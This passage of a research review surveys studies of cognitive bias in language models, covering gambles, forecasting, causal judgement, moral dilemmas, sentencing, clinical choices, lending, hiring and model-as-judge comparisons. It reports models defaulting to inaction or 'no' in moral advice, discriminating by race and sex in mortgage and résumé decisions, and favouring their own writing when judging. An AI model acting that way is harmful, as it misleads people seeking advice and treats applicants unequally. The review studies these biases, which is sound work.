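Across the four model families, the advanced models gave rational answers about 41 percentage points more often than the older models on belief questions, but about 23 points less often on preference questions. Similarly, larger models gave rational answers 24 points more often than smaller ones on belief questions and 33 points less often on preference questions. The larger models also gave human-like answers to preference questions about 22 points more often, but this difference could be due to chance. Some of the lost rational answers were replaced by answers that were neither rational nor typical of people.

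The part of this result about preferences rests on only six questions, and as the table shows, the figure for a single question can go from 0 to 100 percent between models of similar ability. The comparison by size is also rough, because Bini and colleagues class GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4 without knowing how many parameters it has, and GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4 on a standard test of general knowledge. They released the study as a working paper without peer review.

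The experiments in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) found the same split within a single task. GPT estimated the probability that a stock was good and gave investment advice. Emotional cues did not affect its probability estimates, but its choices still went wrong, as the title indicates. The estimates were too cautious, however, when a stock was very likely to be good.

### Forecasting a random series

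Bini and colleagues also gave six of the models, those that could read images, a forecasting task designed for people. A computer generates a series of numbers by the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where μ is a constant, here 0, and εₜ is a random shock. The persistence ρ measures how much of one value carries over into the next. If ρ is 0.4 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 20. People typically forecast something higher, as if ρ were larger than it is, and they exaggerate most when the true ρ is low.

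For each of 600 series, the models saw a chart of 40 past values and predicted later ones. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash exaggerated the persistence of the series, as people do. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true persistence when they predicted one step ahead, but they also exaggerated it at five steps ahead, where people's forecasts are worse too. Telling the models more about the rule behind the series brought the bias back even in one-step forecasts, although the same information makes no difference to people's forecasts.

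The computer generated the series for the experiment, so no model could have memorised the answers. Forecasting real events is similar, because their outcomes cannot appear in text written beforehand. The results suggest that the gain in belief tasks is real but fragile, since either a longer horizon or a fuller description undid it.

To test preferences, Bini and colleagues gave the models 1,000 price charts of real stocks and asked how much of a sum of money to invest in each. People tend to invest more when the eye-catching days on a chart were good ones. The researchers report that larger models also relied more on this feature, and call this more human-like. The evidence for this is limited, because only the larger Claude model clearly favoured the charts that people favour. On the main measure, the larger model's effect (the smaller model's effect plus the extra effect of size) is about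 +0.017 for Claude, −0.002 for GPT and −0.008 for Gemini. The larger Gemini model still avoided the charts that people favour, though less than the smaller one did.

### Possible causes, and instructions to be rational

Bini and colleagues suggest two explanations for the split but tested neither. Preferences may become more human-like partly because newer and larger models rely increasingly on RLHF, and beliefs may improve because more data and computing power help a model find the statistical truth. Their own description of the models counts against the first explanation, because it lists RLHF for all twelve, including the older ones that gave fewer human-like answers. The explanation could still be right if companies used RLHF more heavily over time.

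Instructions to be rational helped a little. When an added sentence asked the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions. Asking it to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions and had no measurable effect on belief questions.

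More elaborate instructions did not make the answers more rational. On the three questions about prospect theory, a four-step guide to calculating expected utility produced no significant change compared with the single sentence. Another version gave the model a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told it to avoid the mistakes described there. Rational answers fell by about 29 points, and human-like answers rose by about 20. Trying to remove a bias by describing it in the prompt could therefore make the bias stronger, at least in models of this generation.

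### Reasoning models and gambles

Later models behave differently. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States choices between gambles. They compared these choices with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the higher average payoff. Three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the agent closely, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models, which lack reasoning training, the correlations were below 0.5. These included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

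People's choices barely correlated with the imaginary agent's (0.14). The researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to choose differently from the agent. The leading models' choices did not resemble people's much either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42.

Describing the same gamble as a gain or a loss changed the conversational models' choices considerably more than the human volunteers' choices, which is a case of amplification. The reasoning models' choices barely changed with the description or the order of the options.

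Some openly available models come in two versions, one trained for mathematical reasoning and one for conversation. In the pairs built on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B, the reasoning version was closer to the payoff maximiser. This fits the expectation that training on checkable problems takes a model beyond imitation. However, Ge and colleagues saw no systematic effect from the training stage that rewards checked answers, and they suspect that the difference arises earlier, when the model learns from example solutions.

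The researchers also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. Conversational models then moved sharply toward human choices and away from the payoff maximiser's. The three leading reasoning models changed less, but most of the open reasoning models changed a lot. This matters because decision-makers outside the laboratory more often have past results than exact probabilities.

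Bini and colleagues, by contrast, saw preferences become less rational as models advanced. An important reason for this apparent contradiction is that their earlier study included no reasoning models, and its advanced models resemble Ge's conversational group. The questions also differed. Ge and colleagues used variations on three pairs of gambles and did not ask about delayed rewards or unknown odds.

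The two studies also score choices differently. In Kahneman and Tversky's pair of problems, every option leaves you $1,500 richer on average, so an agent that considers only the average has no preference among them. It could choose the sure gain in one problem and gamble on the loss in the other without contradicting itself. A model could therefore match Ge's ideal agent perfectly and still count as human-like in the study by Bini and colleagues.

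### Judging causes

Suppose a car won't start, either because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty. If you find that the tank is empty, you have less reason to suspect the battery than if the tank were full. Psychologists call this *explaining away*, and people usually do too little of it.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested how likely more than 20 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge a cause to be, and compared their answers with those of 48 New York University students in an earlier experiment. The questions described two independent causes of one effect, in stories about the economy, the weather or society. The students rated a cause only about 10 percentage points less likely when the other cause was present than when it was absent. Most models lowered their ratings by much more.

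The students also made an error that most models avoided. When they did not know whether the effect had occurred, they judged one cause more likely if the other was present, although the instructions said the two were independent. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), a smaller study by the same group, had found no explaining away in GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro and the most in GPT-4o, so the ability to explain away seems to have come with later models.

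Human text therefore does not force a model to repeat these errors. But the first of them may not always be an error. Dettki and colleagues describe the judgments with a formula for the probability of the effect:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁(1 − m₂)^C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if its cause is present and 0 if absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Suppose each cause is present half the time. If each always produces the effect when present, and nothing else can, the correct adjustment is 50 points. If each produces it half the time when present, and b is 0.3, the correct adjustment is only about 12 points, close to what the students gave.

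Cars can also fail to start for other reasons. When Dettki and colleagues fitted the formula to the answers, they found that the students made more allowance than most models for causes the questions didn't mention. The questions didn't say whether to consider such causes and gave no base rates, so there was no correct number to compare either group with. The researchers conclude that models follow stated rules more strictly, and warn that this could work badly where uncertainty is unavoidable. An official who hears two possible reasons for a gap in an applicant's story, for example, should allow for others.

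### Why other studies report more bias

Knipper and colleagues tested models including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1, and got less favourable results. Average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8 to 57.3 percent, and nearly every model showed some bias. Larger models tended to do better, but the size of the benefit is unclear because the abstract describes 39.5 percent as the share of cases in which a larger model can reduce bias, while the introduction describes it as the largest reduction in bias.

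Much of the difference from the other studies probably comes from scoring. Knipper and colleagues count how often a model picks an answer they labelled biased. On a question with two options, random guessing would produce the biased answer half the time, so a rate near 50 percent may indicate noise more than bias. Answers unrelated to the question count as unbiased, which makes models that give such answers look less biased. The study also had no human baseline, so we cannot tell from the rates whether the models inherited, amplified or reduced human biases.

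Some of the labels are also debatable. The researchers illustrate representativeness, the habit of judging by resemblance to a stereotype, with an electrician and a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, the other dress trousers and a shirt. The researchers count choosing the second as the therapist as bias, reasoning that either is equally likely. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence. If the test questions resemble this example, they penalise some sound reasoning, and representativeness was one of the biases for which the models scored worst.

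Keshavarz, Seagraves and Sirmans tested 48 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on financial decisions. The tests covered 11 biases, with 25 pairs of prompts for each, according to LeCompte's *AIs Only Human?* (2026). One prompt in a pair might give a bond a 90 percent chance of keeping its investment-grade rating, and the other a 10 percent chance of losing it. Models were much more likely to recommend an investment under the positive wording, according to Schmitt's *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (2026), an account from Auburn University, where Sirmans teaches.

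Newer models in that study were less prone to framing and anchoring but much more averse to losses. Bini and colleagues found a similar split, with logical errors shrinking while attitudes to risk became more human. The increased loss aversion fits less well with Ge's results, in which the three leading reasoning models weighed gains and losses about equally. The difference may be due to the setting, since a bare gamble prompts calculation, while a question about an investment may prompt the caution of a financial adviser, which a model could have learned from text or from raters. Giving the same models both kinds of question would test this explanation.

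In *Fin-Bias* (2026), models read long analyst reports, some containing fake opinions, and made investment decisions. They agreed with the analysts' ratings much more often when the ratings appeared in the text. The study disputes the assumption that larger or more advanced models reason more independently. A model that scores perfectly on probability puzzles may therefore still repeat an analyst's bias after reading the analyst's opinion.

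### Famous questions in the training text

Many of these tests use questions that textbooks, lectures and blogs have discussed for decades. In the best known, respondents read about Linda, a politically active woman, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second option can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but many people choose it. The four large models in the study by Bini and colleagues avoided this error in every run. They may have reached the answer by reasoning or learned it along with the question.

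Memory can't explain all the results. *AI biases work* (2024), a set of experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reports that GPT-4 got a Linda problem wrong. Llama 3 70B answered the Linda problem correctly, but in 76 of 100 runs it failed a well-known card puzzle that tests whether people look for evidence against a rule. Different model versions and prompts could account for some of these results, but the failures show that a model can still get a familiar question wrong.

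Familiarity with the test problems could also bias the results. Discussions of the Linda problem usually explain the right answer, while discussions of Kahneman and Tversky's gambles focus on what most people chose. A model trained on both would give rational answers about beliefs and human-like answers about preferences, even without reasoning about either. This is more plausible because models gave fewer rational answers after reading a summary of prospect theory, although that summary was in the prompt and not in the training data.

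A model asked "which do you prefer?" might answer with what it predicts a person would prefer. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, asked several models to predict the choices of 1,648 people in six classic problems. The predictions reproduced people's framing and status quo effects, and those of the GPT-4 family were closer to human choices than those of GPT-5. A test that asks only for a choice therefore can't always show whether a model shares a human bias or is only predicting it.

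The best protection against models recognising familiar questions is to change the questions. Ge and colleagues wrote gambles that resembled the classic ones without copying them. Dettki and colleagues replaced words such as "interest rates" with random strings of letters and digits, and added irrelevant sentences to some prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern of judgments stayed nearly the same across these changes. Smaller and older models shifted more, though many became steadier when asked to reason step by step. So the strongest models' success on these causal questions does not seem to depend on recognising the stories. However, the researchers had no human answers to the altered versions for comparison.

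### When a human-like preference is an error

A wrong answer to the Linda problem breaks a law of probability. The preferences in these studies are harder to judge, because expected utility theory lets people value outcomes as they like and mainly requires their choices to be consistent.

Knipper and colleagues illustrate bias with a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning 200 and a 20 percent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so they count taking the sure 100 as biased. But if each doubling of wealth is worth the same to the player, a common assumption in economics, the better choice depends on how much the player already owns. A player with 1,000 coins should gamble, while one with only 60 should take the sure 100, because losing would leave them with 10. The question doesn't say how much the player owns, so the cautious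 answer can't be called an error.

The same applies to Ge's payoff maximiser. It is one of many possible consistent agents, and a pensioner with modest savings would be unwise to invest as it does. The low correlation between people's choices and its choices shows that people are not indifferent to risk. That is not a mistake in itself, and inconsistent choices are better evidence of one.

Even some inconsistencies depend on how people read the question. In a famous problem about a disease, people choose differently depending on whether the options mention lives saved or lives lost. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, cites work by Mandel in which this effect largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for how people interpret the numbers. Someone who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" is not comparing the same options in the two versions. A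 language model that learned from ordinary usage could read the sentence that way too.

Ambiguity aversion is even more controversial. All four large models chose known odds over unknown odds every time, and most people also prefer known odds. Under expected utility theory, this pattern is irrational because no single set of probabilities can justify the choices. But a person might reasonably avoid a bet when someone else knows the odds and she does not, so the models may have learned sensible caution from people. If the preference is a mistake, they reproduced it more uniformly than people do, since some people choose the unknown odds and these models never did.

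## Experiments on moral advice, sentencing, medicine and hiring

Judges, doctors and employers make decisions that affect other people, as does anyone deciding whether to report a colleague, whereas someone who turns down a gamble mostly bears the result herself. Researchers have given language models all these kinds of decisions involving other people, and have sometimes compared the models with professionals who make them.

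### Advice to do nothing

Some parents refuse a vaccine because of its side effects and accept a greater risk from the disease it prevents. Psychologists call this *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested for this bias in people and in language models.

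In their first study, 285 people from a representative sample of Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought. In these, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did. In the other 13, cost-benefit reasoning conflicted with a moral rule. The models usually endorsed inaction in these dilemmas, and did so more often than people did.

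*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule. Strictness about moral rules alone would not explain this preference, although it would also lead a model to recommend inaction often, since most moral rules forbid things.

For the second study, with 474 new participants, the researchers reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The models again favoured inaction, and most also leaned towards answering "no", whichever option "no" stood for. The third study, with 491 participants, adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Both leanings appeared again. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people's answers to the two wordings differed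 by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the models' differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

The wording of a dilemma can reverse a model's advice. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. If a model answers "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to help?", it is advising you to stay on the call. If it also answers "no" to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?", it is now advising you to go and help, even though the situation is the same.

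Omission bias produces a different contradiction. If the meeting hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate, helping means staying where you are. A model with omission bias will tell you to stay on the call in the original story and to stay with your roommate in this one, even if the question's wording doesn't affect its answers. To separate omission bias from the effect of wording, a researcher has to vary both the wording and the starting point.

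Omission bias may also explain some of the models' altruism. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 404 Media reports that they chose it 99.25 percent of the time on average when it only required them to carry on as before.

The lean towards "no" is an error by any standard, because it makes the advice depend on the grammar of the question. Omission bias is harder to judge. Many philosophers believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. An adviser who knows only one paragraph about your life also has reason to be cautious, since an action may be harder to undo than a delay. But neither defence helps much in the roommate case, because leaving a call does nobody serious harm and can't sensibly wait until tomorrow.

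These results come from models released in 2024, and the bias towards answering "no" may vary by version. An earlier account of the research, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported no such bias in GPT-4o. A fourth study by Cheung and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning causes both biases.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, your car has hit a deer that is now lying in pain on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, he is waiting for your word, and the question is whether you will have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop him. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in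 the second.

The models answered "no" to both versions in 6 to 55 percent of the dilemmas. Larger models did this less often than smaller ones from the same family. The rate for Llama 3.1 was 49 percent with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 11 percent with 70 billion. The drops were smaller for Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5.

"No" is the answer that leaves things as they are in both versions, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100 percent for omission bias. The rates may therefore partly measure the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found separately.

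The rates also don't show how common the problem is in general. Lee and colleagues told another model, GPT-4.1 mini, to reason according to five moral philosophies in turn, and kept a dilemma only if at least two of the philosophies led to firm and opposite verdicts. The eight models averaged about 30 percent on these dilemmas and about 17 percent on a random sample from the full pool of 657. No people took the test, so it doesn't show whether the models amplified or reduced a human bias.

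Prompting the models to think before answering had mixed effects. On average, models answered "no" to both versions less often if they first reasoned step by step or stated a moral principle, but more often if they had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already chosen inaction then uses its reasoning to justify that choice. The prompts that reduced double "no" answers also made models more likely to answer "yes" to both versions, which is just as inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of double "no" answers but by far the highest rate of double "yes" answers, at 23 percent.

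Some reasoning models do not lean towards inaction in the best-known dilemma of this kind, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you pull a lever that diverts it towards one. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the answers of two models, each asked 1,000 times for advice on whether to pull the lever. GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5 percent of the time, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did so 99.2 percent of the time. When the only way to save the five was to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never said "yes", and o1-mini did in 40 percent of its answers. Both problems are so famous that they must have appeared many times in the models' training data, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar dilemmas.

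### Answers that change with the labels

In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world judged whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto (2024) gave similar choices to language models and found that the models shared several human preferences. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated the experiment with small changes to the prompt.

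The original prompt called the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg changed these labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the small model Llama 2 7B chose (B) in nearly all its valid answers, and its apparent moral preferences almost entirely reversed.

Because the scenarios were unbalanced, a model that always picked the same label seemed to have moral preferences when it should have shown none. When the options differed in the number of people at risk, choosing Case 1 spared the larger group about three-quarters of the time. Choosing Case 1 also usually spared old people rather than young ones, and pets rather than humans.

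Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and asked four openly available models the same questions in 16 versions, which differed in details such as the labels, the order of the options and the punctuation. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6 percent of cases. The other three did so in 1.3 percent of cases or fewer.

A model that chose between the two answers at random would pass this test in 0.003 percent of cases, so Llama 3.1 70B was far from guessing. A single change to the prompt altered about 16 percent of its answers on average with the "Case" labels, and about 25 percent with the letters.

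Its consistency also depended on how the options differed. Oh and Demberg selected pairs of options that differed in only one respect and compared its answers to three wordings of the question at a time. The three answers disagreed in 16 percent of the choices between humans and pets, 22 percent of those between more and fewer lives, and 70 percent of those between men and women. Three answers chosen by coin toss would disagree 75 percent of the time.

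Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in such dilemmas. That fits the small models, but the result for men and women could also mean that the models had no preference between saving a man and saving a woman. Many people would say that a model should have no such preference. Because the prompt demanded one of the two options, a model without a preference could not express this and could choose only by the label.

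The experiment shows that a study with one wording and one order of options can report a moral preference that isn't there. Cheung and colleagues' finding doesn't depend on any one version, because they changed the wording on purpose and their finding is the contradictions that resulted. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, which covers 52 models, reports that proprietary models and larger open ones were relatively close to human judgments. It emphasises agreement on sparing humans before animals and more lives before fewer, which were also the most stable preferences in the relabelled tests. Claims about finer preferences, such as between fit and unfit people, need much stronger evidence.

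### Sympathy and prestige in court

The *halo effect* is the tendency to let one impressive trait influence unrelated judgments, as when a defendant's likeable personality or a witness's famous university sways a judge's decision. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models for this bias: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1, and the Instant and Thinking versions of ChatGPT 5.

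In an employment discrimination case, only the prestige of the company varied. In earlier research, people made the prestigious company pay about three times as much as the less prestigious one. Four of the models made it pay between 1.6 and 2.1 times as much, and Gemini about 3.1 times. In a case about theft from patients, people give a high-status thief a sentence about eight months longer than a low-status one. DeepSeek gave a doctor about a year more than a receptionist, while the gap for the three other models that answered was about three months or less, in either direction. The status of an expert witness's university also affected the models' judgments less than people's.

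The models did worse on the *virtuous victim effect*, the tendency to think someone more moral because another person has wronged her. In the test, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The breakage isn't evidence about Lucia's character, but in the earlier human study it raised her moral rating by about 0.5 points on a nine-point scale. The increase was 0.5 points for DeepSeek, 0.7 to 1.4 for Claude and the two ChatGPT models, and 1.9 for Gemini.

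The results for sexual assault can't support a conclusion. ChatGPT 5 Instant gave the woman the maximum score of 9 even in the version where nothing happened to her, so her score could not rise. Liu also reports that the models, unlike people, did not rate a victim lower for having at first consented to intimacy, but only the two ChatGPT models scored both kinds of victim, and both gave the maximum each time.

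The study is small, with about ten valid answers per prompt, and it took its human figures from earlier research with different cases. The answers also varied widely. In the discrimination case, Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million on the same facts, so the parties could receive very different awards even if the average bias were reduced.

Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The study varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent, and GPT-4o did the opposite. Attempts to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges failed.

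Law students had also taken part in the earlier experiment, and their decisions resembled those of GPT-4o. The model therefore eliminates a bias relative to federal judges but not relative to law students.

The judges may also have been right. Eric Posner described these results in a public lecture in April 2026, along with an experiment on deciding which state's or country's law applies to a dispute. Judges in that experiment disagreed with one another and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and correctly. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he suggested that this apparent strength may be a weakness, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. On this view, experienced judges use sympathy to notice when a rule would produce an injustice that its drafters didn't foresee. The opposing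 view is that a defendant's fate shouldn't depend on how well his lawyer tells his life story. The sympathy experiment can't settle this disagreement, because it measures how much sympathy affects decisions and not how much it should.

Posner explains the difference by arguing that AI learns the "official story" of law from published opinions, in which judges give legal reasons and leave out whatever else influenced them. If so, GPT-4o did not pick up the judges' sympathy because judges don't write it down. Training on human text would then pass on the biases people express or defend in writing more reliably than the ones they conceal. This may be good for courts, but it also means a model can lack useful habits that professionals never describe.

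In a larger comparison, three models and 123 retired judges sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* reports that the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Some of this difference is to be expected, because repeated answers from three models are more like a few judges sentencing repeatedly than like 123 different people. The study also measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence. That average includes any bias the judges share, so a model that matched it perfectly would be just as harsh or lenient as they are.

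### Doctors and caseworkers

In 1982, McNeil and colleagues asked doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The doctors chose surgery 84 percent of the time when they saw its survival rate, but only 50 percent of the time when they saw the equivalent death rate. In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (NEJM AI, 2024), Wang and Redelmeier put a similar question to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The models recommended surgery in 75 percent of cases with survival rates and 12 percent with death rates, a gap of 63 percentage points, compared with 34 for the doctors.

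Wang and Redelmeier tested AI models for ten biases using clinical cases and found most of them. In a test of hindsight bias, the models judged the same emergency treatment inappropriate 85 percent of the time if the patient later died, but never if the patient recovered. The biases were generally larger than those found in earlier research on practising doctors, although the doctors and the models did not take the same test at the same time.

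The main exception was a question about a positive screening test. When a disease is rare, many positive results are false alarms. People tend to neglect this, but the models accounted for it correctly. The exception matches the split between belief tasks and preference tasks in the economic experiments, because a formula can answer the screening question but can't determine whether a patient should prefer surgery. Both models are several generations old, and the reasoning models that later resisted framing in gambles might also resist it here. This needs to be tested with clinical cases, because a doctor's recommendation involves more than calculating an average payoff.

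Public agencies must choose whom to help first when they cannot serve everyone in need. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, asked models to decide who should have priority for homelessness services. They used real records of people who had sought help, and ran the models on their own computers to keep the records confidential. The rankings varied between runs of the same model and between models, and they differed from those produced by the scoring systems that agencies use to measure vulnerability.

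When the task was to choose between two people, however, the models' choices broadly resembled those of lay volunteers. This offers little reassurance, because the volunteers had no training in the work, and agencies adopted scoring systems partly so that help would not depend on a stranger's impression of who seems most deserving. A model that agrees with the public could reproduce the impressions that the scores should keep out. The scores aren't neutral either, since each reflects a political choice about which kinds of need count most. Experienced caseworkers would be a better baseline than lay volunteers for deciding whether to use a model.

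The inconsistency between runs causes a separate injustice. If a family's place in the queue changes when someone runs the model again, that place still depends partly on chance, as it does when different officials handle people's cases.

### Changing only the name, sex or race

Lending and hiring are well suited to a test of equal treatment in which a researcher changes only the race, sex or name in an applicant's file.

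*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2025) combined data from real mortgage applications with randomly assigned races and credit scores. The language models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gaps were widest for applicants with low credit scores and for risky loans. The researchers estimated that a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. The gaps appeared in several generations of models from three companies.

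A single instruction to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. With the gambles, by contrast, a summary of known biases made the models' choices worse. The loan instruction may have worked better because "ignore race" specifies what to leave out, whereas a model told to "avoid the mistakes people make with risk" must still work out which choice is the mistake. Bowen and colleagues did not give the altered applications to human loan officers, so we can't tell from their study whether the models amplified or reduced lenders' bias. The models' recommendations did correlate strongly with lenders' decisions in the real cases, which is consistent with the models having inherited that bias.

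*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) provides a good human baseline for hiring. The researchers sent more than 80,000 fictitious applications to large American companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of hearing back by about 2 percentage points. Applications with male and female names got replies equally often on average, though some companies favoured men and others women.

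An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and Black men lower scores than comparable white men. The researchers estimate that, at a typical hiring cut-off, these differences would change an applicant's chances of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. The penalty for Black men is roughly as large as the one employers impose, but employers on average do not favor women.

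Other experiments found the opposite result for race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details to hiring prompts that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates. These details led to differences of up to 12 percent in interview rates, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Instructions against bias that had worked with simpler prompts no longer worked reliably. The one-sentence remedy for mortgages may therefore be less reliable in practice, since a bank would also surround it with pages of policy.

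Results on moral dilemmas also vary. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models, using dilemmas where the people involved differed in protected attributes (traits such as race or sex that discrimination law covers). All the models showed significant biases, but the direction of bias depended on the model and the kind of dilemma. The open-source models more strongly preferred marginalised groups.

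Models do not simply inherit society's prejudices. Some penalise a group that employers also penalise, others favour that group, and the direction can also change with the surrounding instructions. Pretraining text may carry the older prejudice while fine-tuning pushes against it, sometimes too far, but these audits can't test that explanation because they examine only finished models. A preference that runs against the historical pattern still treats rejected applicants unequally. If an employer tests a model with a short prompt and then adds a company handbook, the resulting system may have a bias that the test didn't show.

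### Biases of models that act as judges

Developers often use one model to compare another's answers, and employers can use models to compare candidates. In these comparisons, models respond to features that have little to do with quality. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* distinguishes a preference for options in a particular position from a preference for options with a particular label, such as "A" or "B".

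Rozado (2025), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between equally qualified male and female candidates for 70 professions. The models chose the woman about 57 percent of the time and the candidate listed first in the prompt more than 60 percent of the time, so a candidate's position in the prompt could matter more than their gender.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether models grading pairs of chatbot answers gave the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. GPT-4 did so in 65 percent of comparisons and Claude v1 in 24 percent; both are early models. The researchers also padded some answers by repeating the items of a list in different words. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer in 91 percent of cases, and GPT-4 in 9 percent.

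Order and length influence people too. Candidates at the top of a ballot gain votes, and a long report can impress a busy reader. The models' preferences differ from people's mainly in strength and in how consistently they apply to every case the same system handles.

The preference for text written by models has less of a human counterpart. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that the better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it favoured that writing. Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had models choose between products, scientific papers and films based on short descriptions, some written by people and some by models. The models chose items with model-written descriptions more often than human volunteers did. Model-written descriptions might be better, and the volunteers' choices give some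 indication of how much better. If employers screen applications with such models, candidates who write their own letters could lose to those who use a chatbot.

Order bias is the easiest of these problems to correct. One can run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. The same method exposes the lean towards "no" in moral advice. It doesn't help with bias towards length or style, because swapping the order of two letters changes neither.

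The table sets these results against their human baselines.

| Study | Human baseline | Model bias compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues, preference for inaction | 285, 474 and 491 people in three studies | Larger |
| Cheung and colleagues, lean towards "no" | The second and third of these groups | New |
| Lee and colleagues, "no" to both versions | None | Unknown |
| Liu, halo effect | Figures from earlier studies | Mostly smaller |
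| Liu, virtuous victim effect for minor harm | Figures from an earlier study | Similar in one model, larger in four |
| Posner and Saran, sympathy | 31 federal judges | Smaller |
| Posner and Saran, sympathy | Law students | Similar |
| Wang and Redelmeier, ten clinical biases | Earlier studies of practising doctors | Mostly larger, but no neglect of base rates |
| Pokharel and colleagues, priority for help | Lay volunteers | Broadly similar choices, with much noise |
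| Bowen and colleagues, race in mortgages | No loan officers took the test | Unknown |
| An and colleagues, Black men | Employers in the study by Kline and colleagues | Similar |
| An and colleagues, women | Employers in the study by Kline and colleagues | New |
| Karvonen and Marks, race in hiring | Employers in the study by Kline and colleagues | Opposite direction |
| Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, order and length | None for these biases | Unknown |
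| Laurito and colleagues, model-written text | Human volunteers | Larger |

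## Surveys comparing model answers with the values of different countries

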